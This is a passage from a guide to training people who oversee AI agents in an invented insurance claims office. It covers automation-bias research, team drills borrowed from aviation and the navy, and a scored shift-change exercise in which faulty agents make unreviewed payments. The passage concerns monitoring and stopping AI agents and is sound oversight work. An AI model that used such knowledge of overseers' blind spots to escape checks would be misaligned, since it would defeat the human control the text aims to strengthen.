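Crews also learn to reconsider a plan, because people tend to continue what they have started. In July, OpenAI resumed its evaluations two days after responders found a serious compromise. Overseers can set a fixed time each day to ask, "Knowing what we know now, would we switch these agents on?", which gives everyone a chance to say no.

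Confirming a message by repeating it works between people as it does in a cockpit, and the handover note already includes this step. An AI agent may repeat an instruction correctly and then fail to apply it, so the clerk has to check its next few decisions to see whether the instruction took effect.

Some overseers work from different cities and never meet. Airline pilots often meet for the first time shortly before a flight, but they can work together because they have learned the same procedures and phrases. Remote overseers can also learn shared procedures and phrases. However, they can't see when a colleague is struggling or tap them on the shoulder, so they need a display of each person's queue and a voice channel for urgent messages. A thumbs-up in a chat window shows that somebody saw a message, but not what they understood.

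None of the evaluations described above trained people to supervise an AI system, so this adaptation is inferred entirely from older settings. The closest work that Roberts and colleagues mention is interaction-based training, which researchers have used with teams that include AI agents. Trainers either disrupt a simulation partway through, so the team has to find a new way to coordinate, or coach members by asking for information that should have been shared by then. Both methods improved coordination, but better coordination with an AI agent doesn't necessarily help people catch its mistakes, which is an overseer's job.

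### A syllabus for the claims office

The veterans' hospitals used one day of training and a year of follow-up, and the invented office can copy that pattern. Because lectures alone achieve little, almost all of the time goes on practice:

| Session | Minutes | What the staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Why good crews fail | 30 | Compare United 173 with the burst-pipe refusals. Each person describes a time when they noticed something and kept quiet |
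| Briefing | 45 | Write and give a five-minute briefing from yesterday's records |
| Workload | 45 | Practise asking a colleague to take cases, and pausing the agents when the queue passes a limit |
| Checking | 60 | Check doubtful claims in pairs with open questions, and restart an agent by saying, verifying and monitoring |
| Speaking up | 60 | Ask the supervisor to stop an agent while she objects that customers are waiting. Then swap roles |
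| Confirming | 30 | Send messages by telephone and chat, and restate them in other words |
| Whole-team exercise | 90 | Handle one staged event that calls for all five skills, then discuss it |
| Follow-up, every quarter for a year | 30 | Review two real events, and decide which skill to practise next |

The supervisor, the analyst and the compliance officer attend along with the clerks, because speaking up is useless if the person who has to listen hasn't learned how. The office should pause the agents for the day. Otherwise 180 cases would pile up during the six hours of training, and the two clerks would need 18 working hours to catch up at their usual rate.

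The office can test its training far more easily than an airline can. If training raised the share of errors the clerks catch from 70 to 80 percent, the office would need about 290 known errors before the training and 290 afterwards to have a good chance of seeing the difference. At 12 wrong decisions a shift, that would take about 24 shifts before and 24 after, and somebody would have to recheck every decision in those shifts to find the errors the clerks missed. The comparison is fair only if the office doesn't change the agents or the policy wording during the whole period.

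## Teaching people to catch an AI system's errors

Team training can teach a clerk to speak up about a wrong refusal, but first she has to recognise that it is wrong. Whether she does depends on what she knows about claims and the agents, and on whether she opens the file. Researchers have tested several ways of teaching people to check automated systems, and most help with one kind of mistake but not another.

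### What a single overseer has to learn

A new clerk in the invented claims office would learn four things, in this order:

1. The task itself. She decides claims from the documents, without seeing an agent's proposal, until her decisions match those of an experienced clerk.
2. How these agents fail. She studies wrong decisions that the office's own agents have made, such as refusing burst pipes under an exclusion for slow leaks.
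3. What to check, and where. She learns which document could prove each kind of decision wrong.
4. How to intervene. On a practice copy of the software, she changes a decision, stops an agent, confirms that it has stopped and reports it.

Training starts with the task itself, because a clerk who can't decide a claim has nothing to compare with the agent's answer. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) warn in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that people who learn with an AI assistant may perform well and feel competent without acquiring the skill, and find out only when the assistant fails. Their paper is theoretical, and they knew of no research at the time on how AI assistants affect users' skills.

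The third item needs more than the advice to "check carefully". A useful list names the evidence that would refute each proposal:

| The agent proposes | Evidence against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse, because the policy has lapsed | A payment that arrived in time | Payment records |
| Refuse, because the leak was slow | A plumber's report of a sudden burst | Claim file and photographs |
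| Pay the repair bill | A bill dated before the accident | The original invoice |

A supervisor can also use such a list to measure what share of the relevant documents a clerk checked. If four documents bear on a decision and the clerk opened two, she checked half. Psychologists in Berlin used this measure to compare ways of training people.

### Warning people, or letting them see the system fail

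*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom the researchers excluded for ignoring the instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and listed the steps to repair it. The students could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and other readings for ten seconds each.

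The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid for an hour, and ten faults occurred. Bahner and colleagues told everyone that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly for half of the students but failed to report two of the ten faults for the other half. The experimenter told this second group afterwards how many faults they had detected.

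The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Only warned | Warned, and saw two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while all seemed well | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
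| Relevant readings checked before a repair | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Seeing the aid miss faults made students watch the instruments more closely and reduced their omission errors at the first missed fault. The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the first difference is too large to be due to chance.

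The warned students caught up at the second missed fault, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. In an office, that first missed fault would harm a customer.

Students who had seen the aid miss faults during practice checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others, and they followed its wrong diagnosis just as often. In an earlier experiment by the same group, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, the aid instead gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Students who experienced these errors went on to check diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard a warning, but they didn't look at the instruments any more often when the aid reported no fault.

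People therefore seem to learn to distrust a particular function of a system while still trusting the rest. The clerks need practice with both the software's wrong proposals and the suspicious claims it doesn't mark. If an office trains them only on wrong proposals, they will probably read proposals more carefully but still miss the unmarked claims.

In both experiments the test came soon after the practice. Neither shows whether the effect would last through a month of correct decisions by the AI system, which is what most overseers see after their training.

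### Why training reduces the bias but does not prevent it

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". But in Skitka's crew experiment, teaching students about the two kinds of error cut commission errors by about a third.

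The two findings are compatible because training can reduce a bias without preventing it. The teaching removed some commission errors but left most of them, and it did not reduce omission errors. The review is right that no briefing makes overseers safe, but a manager who skipped training for that reason would lose a partial benefit.

The causes of commission errors help explain why some remain. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguished three. People may look at only some of the relevant information. They may look at all of it but discount what contradicts the machine, or look without taking it in, as when a reader's eyes pass over a misprint.

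Training people to check more prevents only the errors caused by too little checking. In the life-support experiment, students who noticed that the diagnosis was wrong had opened an average of 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent for those who missed it. But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to refute it. If that proportion held elsewhere, perfect checking would remove at most four fifths of commission errors.

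*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 study of software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions, is less encouraging. It reports that attempts to counter the bias, including exposure to failures, teaching and prompts to verify, have had little success. Researchers disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Exposure to failures reliably makes people check more, but it does not always reduce errors.

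An office could try to address the other two causes by changing how clerks work. A clerk who writes down the accident and invoice dates before reading the proposal has to take in both. A clerk who must record any evidence against the proposal before approving it can't discount that evidence as easily. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments above did not test them.

### When errors are rare

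Errors become harder to catch as they become rarer. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a set of experiments from 2024, found this for machine-learning programs and compared it with the known difficulty of finding rare targets in a search. It also found that people who noticed fewer errors overestimated how good the program was, so an overseer who misses errors has less reason to look for them.

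Even a perfectly attentive clerk would miss more errors if they were rarer. Suppose she has the skill assumed earlier, with a hit rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. She can demand more or less evidence before she flags a decision, and that choice moves both rates together. If she aims simply to be right as often as possible, she should demand more evidence when errors are rare, because most doubts will then turn out to be unfounded. The standard model of signal detection, which treats her doubt as a noisy signal of fixed quality, gives these results:

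| Decisions that are wrong | Errors she catches | Correct decisions she flags |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 4% |
| 5% | 39% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 15% | 0.07% |

The clerk's skill is the same in every row. If she wants to be right as often as possible, she will end up flagging almost nothing as the agents improve, and her accuracy will look excellent.

Training should teach clerks the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a missed error costs the office ten times as much as a needless flag, and 5 percent of the AI agents' decisions are wrong. The best threshold for flagging would then have a clerk catch about 78 percent of the errors and flag about 8 percent of the correct decisions. The supervisor has to tell clerks this and accept the extra flags. Clerks also need to see more errors than the agents produce, because at an error rate of 1 percent, a clerk who checks 120 cases a shift would see about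 six a week. Practice cases can supply more errors, as can errors deliberately seeded into real work.

### When the system is usually right

Overseers of a very accurate system can also make results worse by overruling it when it is right. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which draws on a 2025 paper by Tobias Rieger and colleagues, says that people with a highly reliable aid usually do better than people alone but worse than the aid alone. It suggests this is because people want to contribute, underestimate the system, and trust human judgement more than a machine's. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) likewise reports that people rely more on a more reliable aid, but that the increase is smaller than its reliability warrants.

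Sánchez reports the same pattern in a trial of doctors using GPT-4. Doctors who could consult it scored 76 percent on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

The same problem could arise at the claims office. Suppose the clerk reversed every decision she doubted, without a second look. Out of 240 cases, she would on average correct 8.4 of the 12 wrong decisions and wrongly reverse 11.4 of the 228 right ones, leaving 15 wrong decisions instead of 12. With her hit rate and false-alarm rate, reversing every doubted decision reduces errors only if more than about 6.7 percent of the agents' decisions are wrong. Below that rate, when she doubts a decision, she should check the documents more closely or ask a colleague's opinion.

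In-Mind does not recommend taking people out of the work, because performance would then be only as good as the system's own. It suggests that the system express its confidence as low, medium or high, since people handle exact probabilities badly, and that it state what it is good and bad at. Better still, the system could refer to each person only the cases that person is likely to handle better than it would. These are proposals for designers, but training should also cover the system's strengths and weaknesses. A clerk who knows that the agents read policy terms well and photographs badly can defer to them on the terms and examine the photographs.

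Selective referral has the same weakness as using an agent's confidence to decide which claims get a second reader, but under selective referral no clerk would see the agent's most confident errors.

### Experienced readers go wrong too

In a 2023 study that Sánchez reviews, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested whether long experience in a task makes this training unnecessary. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each into a standard category of suspicion. The radiologists believed that an AI program was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and twelve of the other forty were wrong.

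| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Wrong suggestions misled all three groups, and even the very experienced readers misread more than half of those mammograms. No readers worked without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from those twelve scans being harder.

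*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) had nine readers look at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of their readings as unremarkable without the markings and 23 percent with them. The figure fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent for very experienced readers. The last result is more encouraging, but each group contributed only 30 readings.

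Experience may protect people less against omission errors. In Mosier's 1998 study of professional pilots, the more experienced ones were more likely to miss events that the automation failed to report. This is possibly because radiologists gain experience by looking at scans, whereas airline pilots also spend thousands of hours in which nothing is wrong when the automation reports nothing. An office should therefore train experienced staff as well as new staff, and give the experienced staff more practice with systems that fail silently.

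### Losing the skill to check

Even a well-trained overseer may lose the ability to do the task without the system. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced an AI program that marks suspicious spots on the video. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the program was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after.

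A fall of six percentage points is large, though the data are consistent with anything from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study compared two periods, and other things besides the AI may have changed between them. The centres' total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with the program. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the patients may have differed. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would grow, level off or reverse with practice.

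Older research on pilots makes a real loss of skill more believable. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study of airline pilots who had learned to fly by hand but then spent most of their careers using the autopilot. Their manual skills were rusty but largely intact, while their thinking skills had declined much more. They lost track of where the aircraft was, forgot the next step, or failed to recognise faulty instruments. An AI system that takes over judgement may therefore damage skills more than one that takes over physical work. Macnamara and colleagues add that experts may not notice the decline, because they still perform the task every day and the results are still good.

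The remedy is regular practice without the system, as the American aviation regulator recommends for pilots. The drawbacks depend on where people practice. In the claims office, suppose a clerk takes 8 minutes to decide a claim from scratch instead of 3. Ten such claims a week would take her 50 extra minutes, or about 2 percent of a 40-hour week. If she compares her decision with the agent's before anything goes out, the customer loses nothing and the office also gets an independent check.

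In medicine, having doctors work without an AI system to maintain their skills can harm patients. Sánchez reports a trial of 685 patients in which a detection program raised the share with an adenoma found from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. At those rates, if a hospital examined 100 of every 1,000 patients without the program, about 14 of those 100 would leave with an adenoma that the program would have helped to find. Practising on recorded videos would avoid this, but it would train doctors only to spot adenomas, not to handle the instrument.

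### Patriot crews and the machine they trusted

In the first weeks of the Iraq war, crews trained to run an automated system but not to doubt it shot down two friendly aircraft. The system was Patriot, an American ground-based missile system that detects and classifies aircraft and missiles and can engage them almost by itself. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April another battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

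The British inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on recognising generic threats and included little on the threats they would meet in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. In this respect they were like the participants in the Berlin experiments who practised with an aid that didn't fail.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootings for the army. He concluded that automation had turned operators into supervisors and that the army had not trained them for the new job. Crews practised fixed drills until they could do them fast, but the drills did not prepare them for a track that looks like a missile and behaves like an aircraft. Hawley called for fewer automatic engagements and much deeper training in tactics and judgement. He warned that an automated system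 with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, regardless of the crew's size.

The US Navy's ship-based Aegis system, like the army's Patriot, tracks and engages aircraft. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the two systems and attribute much of the difference between them to doctrine, training and certification. They describe the army's approach as biased towards the system and the navy's as biased towards the human.

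The navy's approach has also led to deaths. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending to attack. Kahn and colleagues treat Aegis as a case in which a bias against the automation did harm. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18, whose crew survived.

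Two weapon systems and a handful of shootings are too few to isolate the effect of training, and Patriot crews also had to defend against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to think. But trainers can still learn from these cases what to rehearse. Crews need practice with situations where the system is wrong and they must overrule it, and with situations where the system is right and they have misread what is happening. If every exercise ends with the human correctly overruling the system, people learn to overrule it, and they may do so when it is right.

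### General AI literacy and competence on one system

Most current courses are broader than this. Employers in the European Union have to support their staff's AI literacy, and general courses are an easy way to do so. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes three-hour sessions for engineers, policymakers and members of ethics committees. After half an hour of theory, groups of up to seven people spend 90 minutes identifying the ethical problems in a realistic case and choosing measures against them, then defend their choices to the other groups. In pilot sessions, participants had trouble linking the problems they found to standard ethical requirements. A clerk might learn from such a session why oversight matters and what an unfair refusal looks like, but not that agent 4 misreads the wording on burst pipes.

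Scores on general tests may be a poor guide to how well people work with a system. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of 13 trainees on a US Navy robotics course that included practical AI lessons. The trainees got better at the practical tasks, but their scores on general AI literacy tests did not reflect this, and those scores did not broadly predict how well they did in a final competition. Questions about realistic situations were much better at predicting performance on some of the other competition tasks. For example, trainees were asked what happens to a program that predicts landing-gear failures if the engineers' reports it learns from only say "mechanical issue".

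With so few trainees, these results are only suggestive, and the scenario questions were themselves part of the competition. Part of the general test was also out of date. Bogart and colleagues removed a question that assumed people could recognise an AI system by its failure to understand irony, because newer systems do understand it.

General training can also leave people open to the errors it warns about. Sánchez reviews a 2025 trial with doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included critically evaluating its output. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, while those given correct advice scored about 85 percent. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not protect the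 doctors from wrong advice in fluent prose. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the work of checking a present-day AI agent.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that good AI performance and brief staff training are not enough in places such as hospitals and aircraft. It recommends that organisations evaluate people and the algorithm together, with the algorithm performing well, moderately and badly. Trainers can use the same three conditions, because a clerk who has practised only with agents that were performing well doesn't know what bad performance looks like.

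A certificate in general AI literacy is a reasonable start for everyone in the office, including managers who never check a claim. But a clerk's permission to oversee the agents should depend on her competence with those agents and that software, and it should lapse when either changes substantially. After an update, she wouldn't need to learn claims again, but she would need a new list of known failures, new practice cases and perhaps a different place to look for the evidence. To find those failures, the analyst should run the new version on old claims with known outcomes before it handles live ones.

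## Practice scenarios for the whole team

A clerk who has proved her competence on the current agents can still fail if a fault appears during a shift change. Handling the fault then depends on several people, so they have to practise it together. Scenario-based training gives them planned, realistic events, each tied to a skill. An observer watches how they respond, and the team then discusses it.

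### From the Vincennes to a training method

After USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy had to explain how a trained crew with correct information on its screens could misread it. A year earlier, the commander of USS Stark had held fire on an approaching aircraft that he took to be harmless, and its missiles killed members of his crew. Telling crews to act faster would have helped on the Stark but made a mistake like the Vincennes's more likely, and telling them to be more cautious would have had the opposite effect.

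According to Klein's *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008), the Vincennes incident made the navy interested in how people decide in real situations, with little time and uncertain information. The Vincennes and Stark incidents also led to a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer* (McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, 1998) summarised its results. Sailors could keep performing well under stress if they had practised managing it, coordinating with each other and thinking critically. To learn this, they needed combat simulations with planned events that gradually increased the stress, and instructors who commented on how they worked and encouraged them to correct themselves.

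The same circle of navy researchers developed event-based training, which Fowlkes, Salas and colleagues set out in 1998. *Establishing a Learning Environment for JSIMS*, a 1997 paper by Oser, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues about a large military simulation, explains why putting people in a simulator and letting them play isn't enough. In free play, whether anyone practises a skill or receives feedback on it depends on chance. A crew could spend a day in a simulator without ever having a reason to contradict its commander.

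Oser and colleagues report that the approach improved the performance of military aircrews, teams in ships' combat centres and teams spread over several sites. They worked at the navy centre that helped to develop the approach, so their report is weaker evidence than an independent trial would be.

### Building an exercise

Rosen, Salas and colleagues (2008), in *Promoting Teamwork*, adapted the approach for trainee doctors in emergency departments. Their eight steps come down to five:

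1. Choose one or two skills. Observers can rate only a few things reliably, and the discussion afterwards works best if it keeps to a few points.
2. Turn each skill into something an observer can see. Nobody can tick off "communicates well", but an observer can tick off "tells the incoming clerk which agents had an update".
3. Choose a situation that calls for the skill. If one expert could solve the problem alone, the exercise tests her knowledge instead of the team.
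4. Plan trigger events, which are changes in what people see or hear that call for a specific response, and write down that response beforehand.
5. Write the scoring sheet and the script, so that everyone running the exercise knows what to do and when, and every team meets the same events.

In Rosen and colleagues' example of a scenario for practising leadership, a 55-year-old visitor collapses in the emergency department. The trainee doctor arrives to find a nurse, played by an actor, shouting orders. The doctor should say that he or she is in charge. Later, a technician presses on the patient's chest too lightly and only 40 times a minute, and the doctor should show him how to do it properly, at 100. An observer ticks whether each response happened and separately marks any that an instructor had to prompt. Because the observer doesn't have to judge how well the doctor responded, two observers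 are more likely to agree. Rosen and colleagues describe the method but did not test whether doctors trained this way treat patients better.

Oser and colleagues recommend testing each skill with several events that vary in difficulty and timing, since one miss may be bad luck. They also distinguish the outcome, whether the decision was right, from the process, whether the team reached it in the right way. A clerk who stops the right agent on a lucky guess has a good outcome and a poor process. The people running the exercise must let participants make their own decisions. The events must also be believable, because otherwise people won't behave as they would at work.

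Roberts and colleagues advise combining observers' ratings and event-based scores with questionnaires and automatic recordings. In an office, the recordings take almost no extra work because the software already logs when each clerk opens a file or stops an agent.

### How airlines and nuclear plants practise

In line-oriented flight training, an airline crew flies a whole trip in a full-flight simulator in real time, from the paperwork to the landing. A session usually lasts about four hours. The instructor plays the air traffic controllers and the cabin crew but does not step in to help. Problems arise as they would on a real flight, and the two pilots have to deal with them together.

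For a long time, much of pilots' other recurrent training consisted of a fixed list of emergencies. According to *Evidence based training (EBT)*, the international standards were based largely on accidents involving early jets, in the apparent belief that repeatedly exposing pilots to worst cases was enough. Regulators added new types of event to the list as they occurred, until programmes were crowded and training became box-ticking. Under the newer evidence-based training, the industry selects topics from accident reports, incident reports and data from ordinary flights, and instructors assess general competencies such as communication, decision making and workload management.

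A full programme of this kind usually runs for three years and gives each pilot at least 48 hours in the simulator. In the sessions described in OPSGROUP's *Expect the Unexpected*, the trainer first watches the pilots handle events they might meet in their own operation and looks for weaknesses. The pilots then practise manoeuvres under pressure. Most of the work comes in the last part, when they face scenarios without knowing what is coming.

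American nuclear reactor operators requalify at least every two years, with a written exam in each cycle and an operating test every year. Many plants schedule a training week about every five or six weeks. In the simulator, crew members have to diagnose a fault, follow the right procedures and keep each other informed. Examiners decide in advance which actions are "critical tasks", those the plant's safety depends on, and a crew can fail for missing one even if its teamwork was otherwise good. This follows the same principle as Rosen's list of responses, but gives some responses more weight.

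Oser and colleagues note that a large military joint task force might train with all its parts less than once a year, in phases spread over months, so people may forget what they learned in one phase before the next begins.

A realistic simulator also teaches people what to expect from the automation. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of ships that sail with little or no crew. It recommends highly realistic simulations for training the people who supervise such ships from shore. It also found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in emergencies and handovers of control, so exercises should include both.

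But if the simulated AI system works perfectly in every exercise and problems come only from outside it, people may learn to trust it too much, as the Berlin students did after practising with a faultless aid.

### What the discussion afterwards adds

After an exercise, the team holds a debrief, which soldiers call an after-action review, to discuss what happened and what to do differently. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples covering 2,136 teams or individuals and found that debriefs improved performance by "approximately 25%", the same gain that Roberts and colleagues report.

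The effect size was 0.67, which puts the average debriefed team ahead of about 75 percent of teams that had no debrief. Without a debrief it would be ahead of 50 percent, so the 25 percent figure is a gain of 25 percentile points, not a quarter more work or a quarter fewer mistakes. The other percentages in the analysis fit the same conversion. This is still a large effect for a discussion that took 18 minutes on average.

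Three samples had unusually large effects, and without them the average falls from 0.67 to 0.54. They matter even more for some of the detailed findings:

| Type of debrief | Effect size, all samples | Without the three largest |
|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team discusses teamwork, and researchers score the team | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team discusses teamwork, but researchers score individuals | 0.41 | 0.41 |
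| With a facilitator | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The case for a facilitator looks strong, but it rests on a comparison with only two samples that lacked one. Debriefs with video or other aids did about as well as those without, and longer sessions did no better than short ones. Many of the studies did not assign teams at random, so some of the gain may come from differences between the teams. An office can reasonably hold debriefs, prepare somebody to lead them and not spend money on cameras.

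Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a discussion as a debrief only if participants worked out lessons for themselves, talked about specific events and had more than one source of information. It also had to aim at improvement instead of judging people. Using exercise scores in appraisals makes that last condition hard to meet, since staff who expect a penalty tend to share less and defend themselves more. The nuclear industry needs tests that can take someone off shift, but the claims office should keep its practice scores out of personnel files.

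### An overpayment at six o'clock

In the exercise, the invented claims office lets its agents pay claims of up to €500 on their own and sends larger ones to a clerk. A faulty update makes agents 6 to 10 apply the limit to each item instead of the whole claim, so they pay a claim for four €460 items, €1,840 in total, without anyone seeing it. The team practises passing on and acting on incomplete information during a change of shift.

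Two clerks are leaving and two are arriving. The supervisor, her deputy, the analyst and the compliance officer also take part, some by telephone. They work on a practice copy of the software with invented customers, so no money moves. One organiser triggers the events and plays the callers, while another keeps score. The office pauses the real agents during the exercise.

| Exercise clock | Event | Cue |
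|---|---|---|
| 17:30 | Agents 6 to 10 receive the update | One line on the common display |
| 17:40 | Agent 7 pays €1,840 without review | A sum above €500 in the payment list |
| 17:50 | A caller with a trivial question interrupts the handover for agents 6 to 10 | The clerks lose their place in the note |
| 17:58 | A customer asks why she has been paid €1,840 when a message promised that a person would check her claim | The call, and the payment list |
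| 18:02 | The supervisor does not pick up her telephone | An unanswered call |
| 18:10 | Agent 9 pays €2,150 without review | The payment list, and the fact that both agents had the update |
| 18:20 | A sales manager wants the agents back on because customers are waiting | Pressure from someone senior |
| 18:30 | The exercise ends | |

The cues have to be fair. It would be unfair to expect the clerk to notice that agent 7 has stopped sending her cases, because each agent sends only about three an hour. If cases arrive at random, there is a 37 percent chance that a given agent will send none in 20 minutes, so a gap of that length is weak evidence of a problem. A payment of €1,840 in a list where nothing should exceed €500 is clear evidence if she looks at the list.

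The script also has to work if the team catches the problem early. If the outgoing clerk spots the first payment and stops agent 7 at 17:41, the organiser has agent 8 make the payment that the customer rings about, so the arriving shift still has something to find.

### Keeping score

The scoring sheet lists what each person should do and by when. The last column shows how an invented team did on its first attempt:

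| Expected action | Who | By | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the update in the handover note | Outgoing clerk, agents 6 to 10 | 17:50 | No |
| Notices the payment and stops agent 7 | Outgoing clerk, agents 6 to 10 | 17:50 | No |
| Returns to the unfinished points after the interruption | Outgoing clerk, agents 6 to 10 | 17:58 | Yes |
| Repeats the main points and asks what has changed today | Incoming clerk, agents 6 to 10 | 17:58 | No |
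| Stops the agent that paid, and checks that it has stopped | Incoming clerk, agents 6 to 10 | 18:01 | Yes |
| Tells the other clerk aloud | Incoming clerk, agents 6 to 10 | 18:02 | Yes |
| Calls the deputy after the supervisor fails to answer | Incoming clerk, agents 6 to 10 | 18:17 | Yes |
| Stops agent 9 | Either incoming clerk | 18:13 | Yes |
| Asks what agents 7 and 9 have in common, and has all five stopped | Deputy | 18:20 | Prompted |
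| Refuses to restart the agents and refers the caller to the deputy | Clerk who takes the call | 18:25 | Yes |
| Lists every payment above €500 since 17:30 | Analyst | 18:30 | Yes |
| Decides whether the office may ask for money back before anyone writes to customers | Compliance officer | 18:30 | Yes |
| Keeps the agents stopped until the analyst has found the cause | Supervisor, on calling back | 18:30 | Yes |

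The team did nine of the thirteen things unprompted, one after a hint and three not at all. The outcome was fairly good. The agents paid out €3,990 without review, and all five were off within an hour of the update. But all three misses came before six o'clock, and the team recovered only because a customer happened to ring. In the next exercise, the team should therefore practise the handover again and spend less time on stopping agents, which these clerks can already do.

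The facilitator then leads the debrief. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the American agency for research on health care quality, recommends recapping the situation and key events, asking what went well and what could go better, and ending with lessons and goals. It also warns against blaming individuals. Questions for this exercise could include:

- When did each of you first think that something was wrong, and what had you seen?
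- At 17:58, what did the incoming clerk know about the update?
- Who did each of you expect to call the supervisor?
- What made it easy or hard to refuse the sales manager?
- If the customer had not rung, when would we have found out?
- What will we change this week, and who will do it?

The facilitator should show the software's log only after people have answered. Differences between their memories and the log are often worth discussing, and people are less likely to notice them if they see the log first.

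A session with a ten-minute introduction, an hour-long exercise and a half-hour debrief takes about 17 paid hours in total for eight participants and two organisers. Four sessions a year would give each participant less than 7 hours of practice, under half of what a pilot gets in evidence-based training.

### Choosing scenarios for a system that keeps changing

An airliner behaves much the same way for decades, so airlines can learn from a long record of what goes wrong. But the office's agents may change every few months, and their next serious fault may be one nobody has seen.

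The responses change much more slowly than the faults. A misread limit, a stolen password and a customer who has learned to trick the agents could all lead to unauthorised payments. In each case someone has to notice, stop the agent, tell the others and find out which payments have already gone out. An office should therefore design its scenarios around those responses and change the fault as needed.

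Oser and colleagues propose a library of events, each linked to a learning objective and a way of measuring it. The claims office could keep such a library as a set of cards. Eight faults, five moments (such as a shift change or the morning after an update) and four complications (such as an absent supervisor) would give 160 possible scenarios. With four exercises a year, staff would meet each fault once every two years without repeating a scenario. After each update, the analyst checks that the cue on every card would still appear on the clerks' screens and rewrites the cards that no longer fit.

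New faults for the cards can come from several places:

- Errors that clerks caught last quarter, and customers' complaints about errors that they missed.
- The analyst's trial of a new version on old claims.
- Incidents at other organisations. The office can recreate the choice that OpenAI's on-call staff faced in June, with a claims agent and a full queue.
- The staff's answers to the question "How could an agent do harm for a week without any of us noticing?"

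Some cards should describe a false alarm. For example, agent 7's payment of €1,840 could be legitimate because the supervisor and the analyst raised its limit at noon and forgot to enter the change on the display. The right response is still to stop the agent, ask, and then restart it with both approvals.

Preparing for unforeseen faults is harder. Once a year, somebody outside the team could choose the fault and tell neither the participants nor the observer. The observer then can't use a list of specific responses and has to record general details, such as who noticed the fault first, how long it took to stop the agent and who never heard about the fault. The scores will be less reliable, but the exercise will be more like a real incident.

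The organisers also have to decide how to produce the fault. They could give a practice agent altered instructions, which makes its behaviour lifelike, but it may not fail when they need it to. They could instead edit the records by hand, so that every event happens at the right minute and all teams face the same test, but the records can start to look different from current agents' work. For a scored exercise, hand-edited records based on last month's cases are probably the better choice.

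None of the navy, airline or medical research shows that practising these responses prepares people for a new kind of failure in an AI agent. The Berlin students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had met, so a scenario library should include at least silent failures and wrong proposals.

### Exercises for AI incidents

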